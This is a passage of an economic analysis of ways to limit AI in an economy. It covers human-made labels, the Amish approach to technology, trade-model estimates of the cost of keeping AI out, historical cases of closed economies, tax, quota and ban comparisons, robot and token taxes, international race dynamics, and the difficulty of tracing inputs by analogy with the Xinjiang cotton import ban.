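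Susskind doubts that all of these limits would hold. A patient who prefers a human doctor to an equally accurate AI may change her mind if the doctor misses 50 cancers in 1,000 and the AI misses one. Tastes could also shift towards machine-made art. Moral objections hold up better if they don't depend on results. Someone who wants human judges because they are fairer would lose that reason if AI became fairer, but someone who thinks that only a person may imprison another would still object.

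He also warns against confusing what people want with how they used to get it. Many taxpayers gave up the personal attention of an accountant and switched to tax software because they only wanted to file their returns. With a "human-prepared" label, the town's accountants would therefore probably keep only the few customers who value talking to them.

### Whether spending would move towards people

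Imas expects much more human work to survive. He draws on the history of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food became cheap, people spent their higher incomes on other things. If AI makes most goods cheap, Imas thinks spending will move to what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of what the customer is buying. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts.

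For this to happen, spending on such services has to grow faster than income. A family might spend $5,000 on them when it earns $50,000, or 10%, and $40,000 when it earns $200,000, or 20%. Imas cites research suggesting that rising incomes account for over 75% of past shifts between sectors, and changing prices for the rest. He also notes that the richest fifth of US households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

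Philip Trammell argues against this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He accepts that richer people buy more labour-intensive things at any given time, but argues that as societies get richer, they also invent new products that compete for the same money. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything else on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as companies introduced alternatives.

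Trammell also stresses that human services take up customers' time. Even a free concert won't attract someone who would rather spend the evening on AI entertainment. In the US, arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of GDP, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%.

Imas says the relational sectors, which include far more than performers, employ nearly 50 million Americans, or roughly three in ten workers. But hospitals and schools employ people largely because machines can't yet do the whole job, so this figure doesn't show that customers value human service for its own sake. Services where a machine is already good enough provide better evidence, and that evidence is mixed. Starbucks is hiring more baristas after deciding it had automated too much, while tax software has replaced many accountants.

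### How much human work would earn

Suppose 20% of all spending goes to human-made goods and services, and 60% of their price goes to workers' pay. The rest goes to rent, materials, machines and profit. Workers' pay is then 12% of all spending. The table shows how this share changes with different assumptions.

| Share of spending on human-made goods and services | Pay is 40% of the price | Pay is 60% | Pay is 80% |
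|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| 20% | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| 40% | 16% | 24% | 32% |

Workers' share of total spending is the share spent on human-made things multiplied by the share of the price that goes to pay. The pay share is easy to overestimate. Restaurants typically spend about a third of their sales on staff, so if the whole human sector were like restaurants and received 20% of spending, workers would get less than 7% of the total. If pay were 60% of the price, people would have to spend all their money on human-made things to keep labour's share at its present level of about 60%.

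Wages could still be good if labour's share of the economy were small. If the economy grew tenfold, a 12% share would give workers twice as much in total as their 60% share does now. Imas says labour's share may fall and argues only that it will remain substantial.

But the workers would depend heavily on the owners of AI. If workers receive 12% of all income and owners the other 88%, and everyone spends the same fraction of their income on human services, owners provide 88 cents of every dollar spent on those services. Cooks and tutors might be well paid, but they would have little economic leverage over their main customers.

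### How the Amish decide on technology

Communities can also limit what their own members use. The best-documented example is the Amish, a Christian group in North America known for horse-drawn buggies and plain clothes. They accept some technology, judging each device mainly by what it would do to family and community life, and their decisions differ from place to place.

Each congregation usually has 20 to 40 families and its own largely unwritten rules, called the Ordnung. If a member starts using something new, such as a solar panel, others may tolerate it for a while to see what happens. If it causes concern, the ministers discuss it, often with those of neighbouring congregations, and the baptised men and women vote on any change. Twice a year, before communion, members confirm that they accept the rules. Someone who keeps breaking them may have to confess in front of the congregation,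 and in serious cases the others expel and shun them.

Many Amish rules allow a device but limit how people own or use it. Around 1910, the Amish in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from their homes. Later they allowed shared phones in sheds at the end of the lane, so a farmer could call a vet but the phone wouldn't interrupt dinner. Most Amish won't own a car but will pay for a ride in one. Their workshops often run saws on compressed air from a diesel engine instead of grid electricity.

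Similar rules for AI would be harder to monitor, because neighbours can see a car in the yard but not whether the outside accountant who does a furniture maker's books uses AI.

### From farms to workshops

The Amish population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to just over 400,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every 20 years. Few outsiders join, so the growth comes from large families and from the roughly 85% of children who choose baptism as young adults.

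This growth and demand from other buyers made it impossible for most families to keep farming in the older settlements. At $20,000 an acre, a 60-acre farm in Lancaster County costs $1.2 million, and a couple with six children would need six of them. Interest at 6% would be $72,000 a year per farm. Most Amish households in the county farmed in the middle of the last century. Perhaps a third do today, and in some other settlements fewer than one in ten do.

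Many families opened businesses instead, building sheds, furniture and kitchens. In the 1990s, the sociologist Donald Kraybill and the historian Steven Nolt found that fewer than one in ten of Lancaster's Amish businesses had failed, whereas about half of new US businesses close within five years. Some had sales of over $1 million a year. Low overheads, family labour and the reputation of "Amish-made" goods all help. That reputation works much like a human-made label and has the same weakness, since a shop can use the word "Amish" loosely. In 2009, a company advertised electric fireplaces with Amish-built wooden mantels around heaters made in China.

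Others took jobs outside the community, where limiting technology at home did not protect them from a collapse in demand. In northern Indiana, around half of Amish men worked in factories before the 2008 financial crisis, many of them building motorhomes and caravans. When Americans stopped buying these, local unemployment rose to nearly 20%, and many Amish workers lost their jobs.

### What the Amish case can show

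The Amish have refused profitable technologies for more than a century while their numbers have grown. This is good evidence that voluntary separation can last, at least where people share a religion, live close enough to notice what their neighbours do, and would lose much of their social life if they left.

The Amish depend on the society around them. They go to ordinary hospitals for surgery, and their churches pool money to pay the bills. They are pacifists, so they rely on the US military and police for protection. They also depend on legal exemptions. Congress excused self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after eighth grade.

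A whole country couldn't copy the Amish arrangement, because the Amish are about 0.1% of the US population and rely on the rest to make steel, antibiotics and diesel engines. A country that gave up AI could import these goods, but it would need exports to pay for them. Amish businesses also sell mostly to customers who earn wages in the wider economy. If AI cut those wages, fewer people could afford a handmade table.

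Leaving an Amish community is also easier than leaving a country. About 15% of Amish children don't join the church, and most of them can find work and a home a few miles away, whereas people who disagreed with a national rule would have to emigrate or obey it. Amish couples have about six children, so their population can more than double each generation even if 15% leave. A community with the average US birth rate of about 1.6 children per woman and the same losses would shrink by about a third each generation.

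## What separation costs, and whether a tax costs less than a ban

A government that wants to keep AI out of a whole economy needs an estimate of the total cost. Economists have made similar estimates for countries that stop trading with the rest of the world. AI services resemble imports in that people who shut them out have to make a replacement or go without.

### A formula for the cost of closing off

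Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, found that many standard models of trade lead to the same formula for this cost. It needs only two numbers. One is λ (lambda), the share of spending that goes on a country's own products. The other is ε (epsilon), the trade elasticity, which measures how easily buyers switch. If ε is 5 and imports become 1% more expensive relative to home products, spending on imports falls by about 5% relative to spending on home products. The loss from ending all trade, as a share of real income, is:

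loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the simplest model, where each country makes one product that no other country makes:

1. The share of spending on the home product depends on how its price compares with the overall cost of living. If ε is 5, λ = (home price ÷ cost of living)^−5.
2. Wages rise and fall with the price of what workers make, so the same ratio shows how much a wage can buy.
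3. If half of all spending goes on the home product, the ratio is 0.5^(−1/5), or about 1.15.
4. Without trade, people spend everything on the home product, so λ is 1 and the ratio is also 1. What a wage can buy falls from 1.15 to 1, a loss of 13%.

In 2000, Americans spent about 7% of their money on imports. If the trade elasticity was between 5 and 10, the range Arkolakis and colleagues take from earlier research, ending all trade would have cost the US only 0.7% to 1.4% of its income.

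Arkolakis and colleagues wrote about trade between countries, so applying their formula to AI is only an illustration. Here, λ is the share of spending on things people make without AI.

| Share of spending on human-made products (λ) | Loss if ε = 10 | Loss if ε = 5 | Loss if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 37% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 60% | 90% |

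A barrier therefore costs little while people spend little on AI, and a great deal once they spend most of their money on it. The cost also depends heavily on the elasticity, which would be low if people could hardly replace what AI does for them. Estimates from trade in ordinary goods may be a poor guide to its value.

The model also assumes that people pay for imports with exports. At λ = 0.1, they would have to export 90% of their output to the AI-run economy. If that economy had little demand for their output, they couldn't import much from it, and a barrier would cost them little. Someone who lives on dividends from AI firms could lose far more, but the model leaves out that kind of income.

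### What the formula leaves out

The formula can badly underestimate the cost of keeping an AI firm out, as the town's accounts show. Its 500 businesses would together pay the AI firm $10,000 a year to do their accounts, instead of paying accountants $1 million. If total spending in the town is $100 million, the AI firm's share is 0.01%. With ε at 5, the formula gives a cost of $2,000 a year, but the businesses would lose $990,000 a year in savings.

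The error arises because an elasticity of 5 implies that when something gets cheaper, people buy so much more of it that their total spending on it rises. But a bakery needs only so much accounting, so it would spend less on accounting as the price fell. A small share of spending on AI may therefore mean either that AI is unimportant or that it has made something important almost free.

The formula also assumes that everyone who loses work to imports finds other work at the going wage. If the accountants found jobs that paid them $1 million in total, the town would gain the full $990,000 from the software. If their new jobs paid half as much, it would gain $490,000. If they found no work, the town would lose $10,000 a year, because the accountants would lose $1 million in pay while the businesses would save only $990,000 after paying the outside AI firm. People who fear mass unemployment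 from AI are therefore unlikely to accept the formula's cost estimate.

The simple formula also leaves out the inputs that firms buy from each other. Arkolakis and colleagues note that it stops working when there are several industries or when firms import things they use in production. Suppose inputs from other firms make up half the cost of everything people make. Losing AI also raises the cost of those inputs, and in a standard version of the model the loss at λ = 0.5 rises from 13% to 24%. Some inputs are also essential. If only AI could keep the electricity grid running, a week without it would cost far more than a week's electricity bills.

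### Japan before and after 1859

Two historical cases are unusually clear tests of what closing an economy costs. In one, Japan's rulers allowed almost no foreign trade from 1639, except with a few Dutch and Chinese ships. Western powers forced the country to open, and trade began on 4 July 1859 under an 1858 treaty.

Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, estimated how much richer Japan would have been if it had already been trading in 1851–53. They took the goods Japan traded between 1868 and 1875, scaled the quantities down to allow for economic growth, and valued them at prices from before Japan opened to trade. If Japan exported silk worth 100 gold coins at those prices and received cloth that would have cost 150, it gained at most 50 coins, and probably somewhat less, because making more silk can raise the cost of producing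 it.

The gain came to about 0.22 ryō (a gold coin) per person. Nobody measured Japan's national income at the time, so Bernhofen and Brown estimated it in several ways and got between 2.4 and 4.1 ryō per person. They conclude that trade would have added at most 8–9% to income.

Almost two-thirds of the gain came from woollen cloth and muskets, which made up only about a fifth of imports. Japan had no sheep, and its weapons had barely changed in 200 years. If AI is similar, most of the cost of a barrier could come from losing a few things that people can't make without AI, rather than services like bookkeeping that they already provide.

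Some workers also suffered large losses that the national figure doesn't show. Bernhofen and Brown cite estimates that imported cotton forced as much as a fifth of the workforce out of textiles, and that the real wages of urban day labourers halved.

### The American embargo of 1807

The United States did the reverse in December 1807. Britain and France were at war and seizing American ships, so Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used monthly prices to work out what the ban cost.

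In 1807, Americans sold about $91 million of goods and shipping services abroad and bought about $85 million of imports for their own use. The embargo raised the price of imported goods by about a third and cut the price of export goods such as cotton and flour by 27%. At those prices, the same imports would have cost $113 million and the exports would have earned $66 million, a gap of $47 million. Irwin allows for the imports that still arrived and for people switching to other products, which reduces the loss to $33 million, or 4.9% of national income. Depending on how easily people could switch, the loss could have been from 4.2% to 5.5%. Irwin's 2001 draft had put it at about 8%.

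Imports were about 12.5% of national income before the embargo. With ε at 5, the trade formula gives a loss of 2.6%, about half of Irwin's estimate, even though the embargo didn't stop trade completely. One likely reason for the gap is that people had little time to adjust. Philadelphia's workshops made more carpets, glass and soap, but farmers on the East Coast couldn't grow coffee.

The costs fell most heavily on places that depended on trade. Nineteen New England members of the House of Representatives had voted for the embargo, but by February 1809 only one of them still wanted to keep it. Congress repealed it the next month.

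### Why shutting out AI could cost more

Both estimates probably understate what a long separation from advanced AI would cost. Trade was a modest part of the American economy in 1807, whereas AI might eventually do most of the work outside the barrier. Japan's 8–9% leaves out most of what the country later gained from foreign machines and methods, because the years Bernhofen and Brown studied came before much of that technology arrived. They think such gains are probably much larger. A barrier against AI would keep out new methods as well as finished products.

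Closing an economy need not cause losses as suddenly as the embargo did. The embargo left Americans with idle ships and unsold crops meant for foreign trade. A country that keeps AI out from the start would have built or grown nothing for trade with AI, so its losses would build up more gradually.

Those losses could still become very large if the barrier slows growth. Suppose two countries each start with an average income of $50,000. One uses AI and grows by 10% a year, far faster than any rich country has sustained, while the other keeps AI out and grows by 2%.

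| | Growing at 2% | Growing at 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | $61,000 | $130,000 | 2.1 |
| After 20 years | $74,000 | $336,000 | 4.5 |
| After 30 years | $91,000 | $872,000 | 9.6 |

Nobody in the slower country has become poorer, but after 30 years it may be unable to afford many things that are common in the faster one. If letting in AI-designed seeds and machines raised its growth to 5% a year, the ratio after 30 years would fall from 9.6 to about 4.

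The gap in average income overstates what wage earners would give up under separation. In Restrepo's model, wages stop growing while output keeps rising. If that happened in the faster country, most of its extra income would go to people who own AI or receive payments from the state, and a worker with neither might do just as well in the separated country.

### Costs and benefits that income misses

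National income is a poor measure of what people lose when they go without a medical treatment. Suppose a country of ten million people bars medicines designed by AI, and one of them would have prevented 300 deaths a year. National income figures would reflect the lost sales and some lost work, but not the lost years of life. US regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, the deaths would cost the country $3.9 billion a year, or $390 per resident. An exception for medicines would avoid this, but similar arguments would apply to better diagnosis and safer cars.

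Income also leaves out some benefits of separation, such as keeping people who know how to work without AI. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a failure that stops AI systems for several months, and that such a failure would cost a country 20% of a year's income if it had lost those skills but 5% if it had kept them. Keeping the skills would then save 0.3% of income a year on average. If the barrier costs 2% of income, failures would have to happen about once every seven years for this benefit alone to justify it. Training a reserve of workers would cost less than the barrier. Five bookkeepers on $50,000 each would cost the town $250,000 a year, about a quarter of what its businesses would save by using the software.

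Influence over the economy is much harder to value in money. Someone who thinks people could permanently lose control of their governments might accept a 37% loss of income to prevent it, but only if they had good reason to think the barrier would work.

### A ban, a quota and a tax compared

Instead of banning AI services or leaving them unlimited, a government could tax them or set a quota, which limits how much of them people may buy. To compare these policies with a ban in the town, suppose the owners of its 500 businesses vary in how much they value dealing with an accountant. The benefit of switching from a $2,000 accountant to the $20 software ranges evenly from $2,000 a year for the owner keenest to switch to nothing for one who relies on her accountant's advice.

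| | No barrier | Tax of $1,000 per set | Quota of 250 sets | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of AI accounts | $20 | $1,020 | $1,020 | None for sale |
| Businesses using AI | 500 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Businesses keeping an accountant | 0 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Loss to businesses | $0 | $375,000 | $375,000 | $500,000 |
| Tax revenue or value of permits | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Loss left over | $0 | $125,000 | $125,000 | $500,000 |

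The tax keeps half of the accountants' customers from switching, at a quarter of the net cost of a ban. It is cheaper because it stops only the customers who would gain least from switching. Keeping the other 250 would cost another $375,000. A tax of $2,000 would stop everyone from switching but cost as much as the ban, so a tax saves money only if the government is willing to let some customers switch.

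Under the quota, the software sells for $1,020, because 250 owners are willing to pay at least that much. Whoever has permission to sell it collects the extra $1,000 on each sale. If the government auctions the permits, it gets the same $250,000 as from the tax. If it gives them to the AI firm, the money leaves the town and the firm has a reason to lobby for keeping the quota. New York City limited the number of its yellow taxis for decades, and by 2014 a single permit could sell for more than $1 million.

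These losses assume that the accountants could earn just as much elsewhere. If they could earn only half as much, each customer they keep would be worth an extra $1,000 to them. The tax would then give them $250,000 and leave the town $125,000 better off, while the ban would leave the town no better or worse off. If they could earn nothing elsewhere, the ban would be better, with a net gain of $500,000 compared with $375,000 for the tax.

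Accountants might also respond by cutting their fees. If they charged $1,000, the same 250 businesses would stay with them without any tax. In that case the tax would protect the accountants' pay rather than their jobs.

A quota protects human work more firmly than a tax as AI improves. If better software raises every owner's benefit from switching by $500, 375 businesses now use AI under the tax and only 125 keep an accountant. Under the quota, 250 still keep one, but AI accounts now sell for $1,520, so the protection costs businesses more. A government would therefore choose a tax to limit the cost or a quota to guarantee a certain amount of human work.

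A government could also require a minimum share of human work instead of capping AI. Canada raised the minimum share of Canadian songs on popular-music radio to 35% in 1999. It applied the same minimum separately to weekday daytime hours, because stations could otherwise have met it by playing the Canadian songs at night. A music service required to offer 35% human-made songs could likewise meet the minimum by putting them where few listeners would find them.

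### Research on robot taxes

Economists who study taxes on automation mostly ask whether such taxes help a government share income more equally. The traditional advice is to leave machines untaxed. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government does better to let firms produce as efficiently as they can and tax people's incomes and purchases instead.

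In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) examine a case where those conditions fail. In their model, robots replace workers in routine jobs and make workers in other jobs more productive. The government knows what people earn but not which kind of worker they are, so it has to apply the same income tax to everyone. If it gives generous support to anyone who earns $30,000, a routine worker on $20 an hour has to work 1,500 hours to earn that, but a consultant on $100 an hour could work only 300 hours and get the same support. A robot tax narrows the gap between their wages, which gives the consultant less reason to cut her hours, so the government can afford to help routine workers more.

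In the model, the best robot tax is temporary. Workers choose an occupation when they are young and can't change it later, so helping older routine workers doesn't discourage anyone from learning other skills, while promising to help future routine workers would. In the December 2020 version, the best tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. It then falls to zero, once the older workers have retired.

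A government might not keep to this plan. By the 2050s a new group of older routine workers would be unable to retrain, and the government would be tempted to bring the tax back to help them. The model also assumes that young people can move into jobs where robots make them more productive. If AI could do those jobs too, the need for support would be much less likely to end when today's workers retire.

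Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also find that a small tax is best, using a formula that depends mainly on how much robots change wages at different income levels. They applied the formula to evidence from US industry between 1990 and 2007, when adding one robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. In their April 2022 draft, the best tax is 3.78% to 6.42%. An MIT News article on the same study, *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), gives a range of 1% to 3.7%. On a $100,000 robot, the tax would be between $1,000 and about $6,400.

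Costinot and Werning also calculate that the best tariff on Chinese imports is only 0.02% to 0.12%. Imports had about as much effect on wages as robots did, but robots make up a much smaller part of the economy, so each dollar spent on robots affected wages more. A larger AI industry therefore doesn't necessarily justify a higher tax rate. They show that the best tax can even fall as automation spreads, because each additional robot may do less to increase inequality.

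These results are a good argument against relying on a heavy robot tax to reduce inequality, at least while governments can redistribute wages through income tax. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the data come from industrial robots that could do only a few tasks. They also leave out the benefits of retaining skills and influence over the economy. A 6.42% tax would also be too small to work as a barrier. It would add $1.28 to the price of the $20 accounts, while the town's $1,000 tax is equivalent to 5,000%.

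### Public finance when wages shrink

Income taxes raise little money if most people have no wages. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers how governments could then pay for services. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, according to the paper's page at Brookings.

They describe two stages. In the first, AI replaces human labour, but people still buy most of what the economy produces, so governments can tax what people spend. The town example shows why there would still be money to tax. If the accountants paid 20% of their $1 million in income tax, the government would lose $200,000 when they lost their work. But the businesses would save $990,000, and a 20% tax on that extra profit would raise $198,000. The government would have to tax different people, but it would collect almost as much as before, as long as it could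 tax the businesses.

In the second stage, AI systems that act for themselves produce most of the value and use a growing share of it, for example to build more data centres. People's spending may then be too small a part of the economy to pay for public services. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow. Suppose AI systems own $100 billion of assets that grow by 10% a year before tax. An annual tax of 8% of the assets collects $8 billion in the first year and leaves them growing by about 2% a year. A 2% tax collects only $2 billion at first, but the assets grow by about 8% a year, and after roughly 24 years it brings in more each year than the 8% tax would.

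Patient people would therefore choose the lower tax. But by then the AI systems would own more than $600 billion, compared with about $160 billion under the higher tax. People would have to be confident that they could still collect the tax from much richer AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could. Someone who shares that doubt has a reason to tax early, even if it raises less in the long run.

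Korinek and Lockwood also recommend treating AI services that consumers buy differently from AI that firms use in production (*The future of tax policy*, 2026). A tax on every sale of AI services would build up along a chain of firms. Suppose three AI firms each add $10 of value to a product, and the government taxes each sale at 10%. The first sells its work for $11 including tax, the second for $23.10 and the third for $36.41. The customer pays $6.41 in tax, more than twice the $3 due if only the final sale were taxed. A single large firm that did all three steps would owe only $3, so the tax would favour the biggest AI companies.

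### Deciding what to tax

Proposals differ over what the tax office should measure. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax on large companies. South Korea has reduced incentives for firms to install robots, and the European Union considered a robot tax but didn't adopt one, according to Dizikes.

The main difficulty with a robot tax is defining a robot. Guerreiro and colleagues use the word for anything that replaces routine workers and makes other workers more productive. That definition works in a model but not in tax law, because the same bookkeeping software might replace a junior accountant in one office and help one in another office take on more clients. A narrow definition, such as a machine with a moving arm, would miss the software.

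Computing power would be easier to measure for tax purposes, because large data centres use a lot of chips and electricity. But if next year's software needs half as much computing to prepare a set of accounts, the tax on those accounts falls by half, even though the accountants are no better off. The tax would also apply to weather forecasts and medical research that replace no workers.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, favours a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The seller would add the tax when a customer uses a model. One advantage is that a country could collect it where people use AI, even if the data centre is abroad. The paper also argues that governments could enforce the tax through existing systems for overseeing computing power.

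Tokens are easy to count but a poor measure of how much human work AI replaces. If preparing a set of accounts takes a million tokens, a tax of $1,000 per million would protect the accountants as well as the tax in the town does, but it would also add about 67 cents to the cost of a 500-word email. A developer could reduce the tax by designing a model with longer tokens, so that the same text contains fewer. A business that runs a free model on its own computer buys no tokens, so a tax on buying them would not apply.

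A tax on AI companies' revenue would not require counting tokens. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a rate of perhaps 3%. In the town, where the AI firm's sales total $10,000 a year, that would raise $300. The tax could raise a lot from a company with billions in sales, but it would neither replace the accountants' income nor stop businesses from switching to AI.

Taxing the finished work may be a simpler way to protect particular jobs. The tax office could charge $1,000 for each set of accounts that arrives without an accountant's signature, and wouldn't need to know which software prepared it. But the government would have to write a separate rule for every occupation it wanted to protect. It would also have to say how much work a signature requires, or one accountant could sign 500 sets for a small fee and none of them would be taxed.

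## Whether the barriers would hold under competition

A country might be able to afford a tax or ban on AI while every other country has one, but find it too expensive once a rival drops its own. Suppose two rivals, Northland and Southland, each decide whether to keep AI out of most of their economy or let it in. Each starts with a score of 10, which combines income, security and how much people value running the economy themselves. Letting AI in raises a country's own score by 3, because the extra income outweighs the lost autonomy. It also lowers the rival's score by 5, because the rival loses export customers and falls behind militarily.

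If Southland stays closed, Northland scores 10 by staying closed and 13 by opening. If Southland opens, Northland scores 5 by staying closed and 8 by opening. Northland does better by opening in either case, and the same is true for Southland. So both open and score 8 each, although they would have scored 10 each if both had stayed closed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that companies and nations developing AI face the same dilemma, because any that hold back may fall behind permanently.

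*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) works out when competing firms face this problem. Suppose automating a task saves a firm $30 but costs ten firms a total of $50 in sales, because the worker who lost the job buys less. The firm that automates bears only $5 of that loss, so it gains $25. But if all ten firms automate one task each, every firm saves $30 and loses $50. Even if they all agreed not to automate, each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

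### When staying closed becomes stable

Greater harm to the rival wouldn't change the outcome. If Southland lost 9 instead of 5 when Northland opened, Northland would still gain 3. Northland would be discouraged only if it suffered harm or a penalty itself. The table's middle column shows such a harm: if either country opens, AI causes a disaster, such as a crash in agent markets that spreads to banks everywhere, and both countries lose 4. In the last column, a group of other countries imposes a penalty of 4 on any country that opens.

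| | Original game | Shared disaster | Penalty for opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay closed | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| Only Northland opens | Northland 13, Southland 5 | Northland 9, Southland 1 | Northland 9, Southland 5 |
| Both open | 8 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| Stable outcome | Both open | Both closed or both open | Both closed |

If the two countries would share a disaster, neither wants to open first, because opening alone would lower its payoff from 10 to 9. But if Southland opens, Northland will follow, because opening would then give it 4 rather than 1. Northland should therefore stay closed only if it is more than 75% sure that Southland will too.

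Researchers disagree about which game describes the race to build superintelligence. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, argue that it is a trust dilemma like the one in the middle column, because racing increases the risk of a great-power war or of losing control of AI. That seems plausible for superintelligence but much less so for bookkeeping software, because a country that lets in the $20 accounts runs little risk of either disaster. The original game therefore probably describes most ordinary uses of AI better.

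The penalty of 4 doesn't require trust, but the group has to detect more than three in four violations. If it detects only half, the average penalty is 2, which is less than the gain of 3 from opening. The penalty would also have to increase over time. If the gain grows by 10% a year, it exceeds 4 after about three years.

### Bread made with AI flour

Violations would be hard to detect because AI can enter a closed economy through ordinary goods. Suppose a baker makes every loaf by hand, but an AI-run mill grinds her flour and an AI system designed her oven. Of the $5 she charges for a loaf, 80 cents pays for flour and 20 cents for the oven. The loaf's AI content is 16% if the law counts only the flour and 20% if it counts both.

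A ban on everything made even partly with AI would cover bread and most other things in the shops, so the government would need to set a threshold. Customs authorities already do this for goods made in several countries, using rules of origin that specify how much of a product's value must come from a country for it to count as made there. Under the trade agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, a car generally avoids tariffs only if at least 75% of its value comes from the three countries. At least 40% must also come from plants or work where pay averages at least $16 an hour. Trade law can therefore set conditions on who does the work as well as where.

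A threshold based on value would weaken as AI got cheaper. If the flour fell to 20 cents and the loaf to $4.40, the flour's share of the price would fall from 16% to less than 5%, though the baker would depend on the mill as much as before. An accountant who used the $20 software and charged $1,000 would be selling accounts with only 2% AI content.

Firms could also combine inputs to get around the threshold. Trade agreements often let a part that meets their local-content threshold count as fully local when it is used in another product. Suppose a similar rule requires 50% of a product's value to come from human work. A carpenter buys $100 of AI-made boards and adds $100 of work to make cabinet doors, which pass. An AI-run factory adds $200 of its own work and sells finished cabinets for $400. The cabinets pass because the doors count as entirely human-made. A second AI-run firm turns them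 into an $800 kitchen, which also passes, though people did only an eighth of the work.

The government could avoid these calculations by regulating only the last step. An inspector could then visit the bakery and check that a person makes the bread. This would be much easier to enforce, but it would protect bakers and not millers.

### Tracing cotton from Xinjiang

The US has tried to enforce an import ban with no minimum threshold. Since June 2022, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act has barred goods made even partly in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where authorities reportedly force Uyghurs to work. China denies this. The ban also covers goods from companies on a US government list. To get an exception, an importer must prove with "clear and convincing" evidence that the goods were made without forced labour.

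Proving this can be expensive. The importer usually pays for storage while US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decides, and CBP can demand a bond worth three times the value of the goods, according to Mondaq's *CBP Just Rewrote The Forced Labor Rulebook*. CBP can refuse a shipment because information about a single supplier is missing.

CBP detained 17,651 shipments between October 2024 and April 2026 and refused entry to 10,959 of them (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, *New Compliance Tools*, 2026). By August 2026, it had refused more than 24,300 shipments worth nearly $1 billion since the law took effect (Troutman Pepper Locke, *DHS Adds 43 Companies to UFLPA Entity List in Largest-Ever Single Expansion*, 2026). Older counts aren't comparable because CBP now counts each import transaction separately (CBP, *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update*).

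The value of stopped shipments fell from $1.78 billion in 2024 to $187.7 million in 2025, according to a Reuters report by Groom. Some of the fall may reflect better compliance. Solar panels and similar goods account for 82% of the value CBP has stopped since 2022, and CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* reports that the top Chinese panel makers now have separate production lines for the US that use no Chinese polysilicon. But enforcement also seems to have weakened for a time. CBP stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, and in September 2026 eight members of Congress wrote to ask why detentions had reportedly fallen (Office of Rep. Chris Smith, 2026). The government has since been more active, adding 43 companies to its list in August 2026 and, Thompson Hine reports, three more in October.

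The law has reduced direct trade. Greenfield, Sytsma and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Forced Labor in Global Supply Chains*, found that direct imports from Xinjiang fell. They estimated that direct imports of at-risk goods from China fell by about 12% and that the prices of those goods may have risen by about 4% (FreightWaves' *US imports high percentage of goods made with forced labor*). CSIS cites BBC tests that found Chinese tomatoes in "Italian" tomato paste sold in Britain and the EU, but in none of the packages tested in the US.

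Tracing works much less well further up the supply chain. In a KPMG survey cited by CSIS, 68% of companies checked only their direct suppliers or those suppliers' own suppliers. Oritain, which tests where materials come from, analyses about 1,000 garments from 40 brands each year. In 2025, 13% of the garments showed signs of prohibited cotton, up from 6% the year before, and 90% of the brands had at least one such garment, up from 64%. Yet 87% of US companies surveyed said they trace their cotton (Retail Gazette's *The invisible cotton problem returning to global supply chains* (2026)). Oritain benefits when brands are worried, because it sells these tests. But in 2024 The Business of Fashion reported on a study by other testing firms that found Xinjiang cotton in 19% of 822 products, and the labels on 57% of those named only the US as the cotton's origin.

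Inputs from AI-run firms would probably be harder to trace than cotton. Cotton keeps a chemical signature of the place where it grew, while flour from an AI-run mill is the same as flour from any other mill. Inspectors would have to rely on records, which AI could help forge. A foreign government could also block access to them. Reisboard, in *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, describes Chinese rules issued in 2026 that restrict gathering information about supply chains.

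### Pressures that grow with time

Both leading AI powers want to use more AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government said it was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A month later, China set a target for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so a state that built a barrier might have to defend it against the federal government. These statements show that both governments believe opening is the better choice, though they don't prove that it is.

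Military needs add to the pressure. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all sell mainly to civilians. A closed country could exempt its armed forces, but they would then have to pay for the technology without civilian customers sharing the cost. If a system costs $10 billion to develop and civilian buyers would have covered $9 billion, closing the civilian market raises the military's bill from $1 billion to $10 billion.

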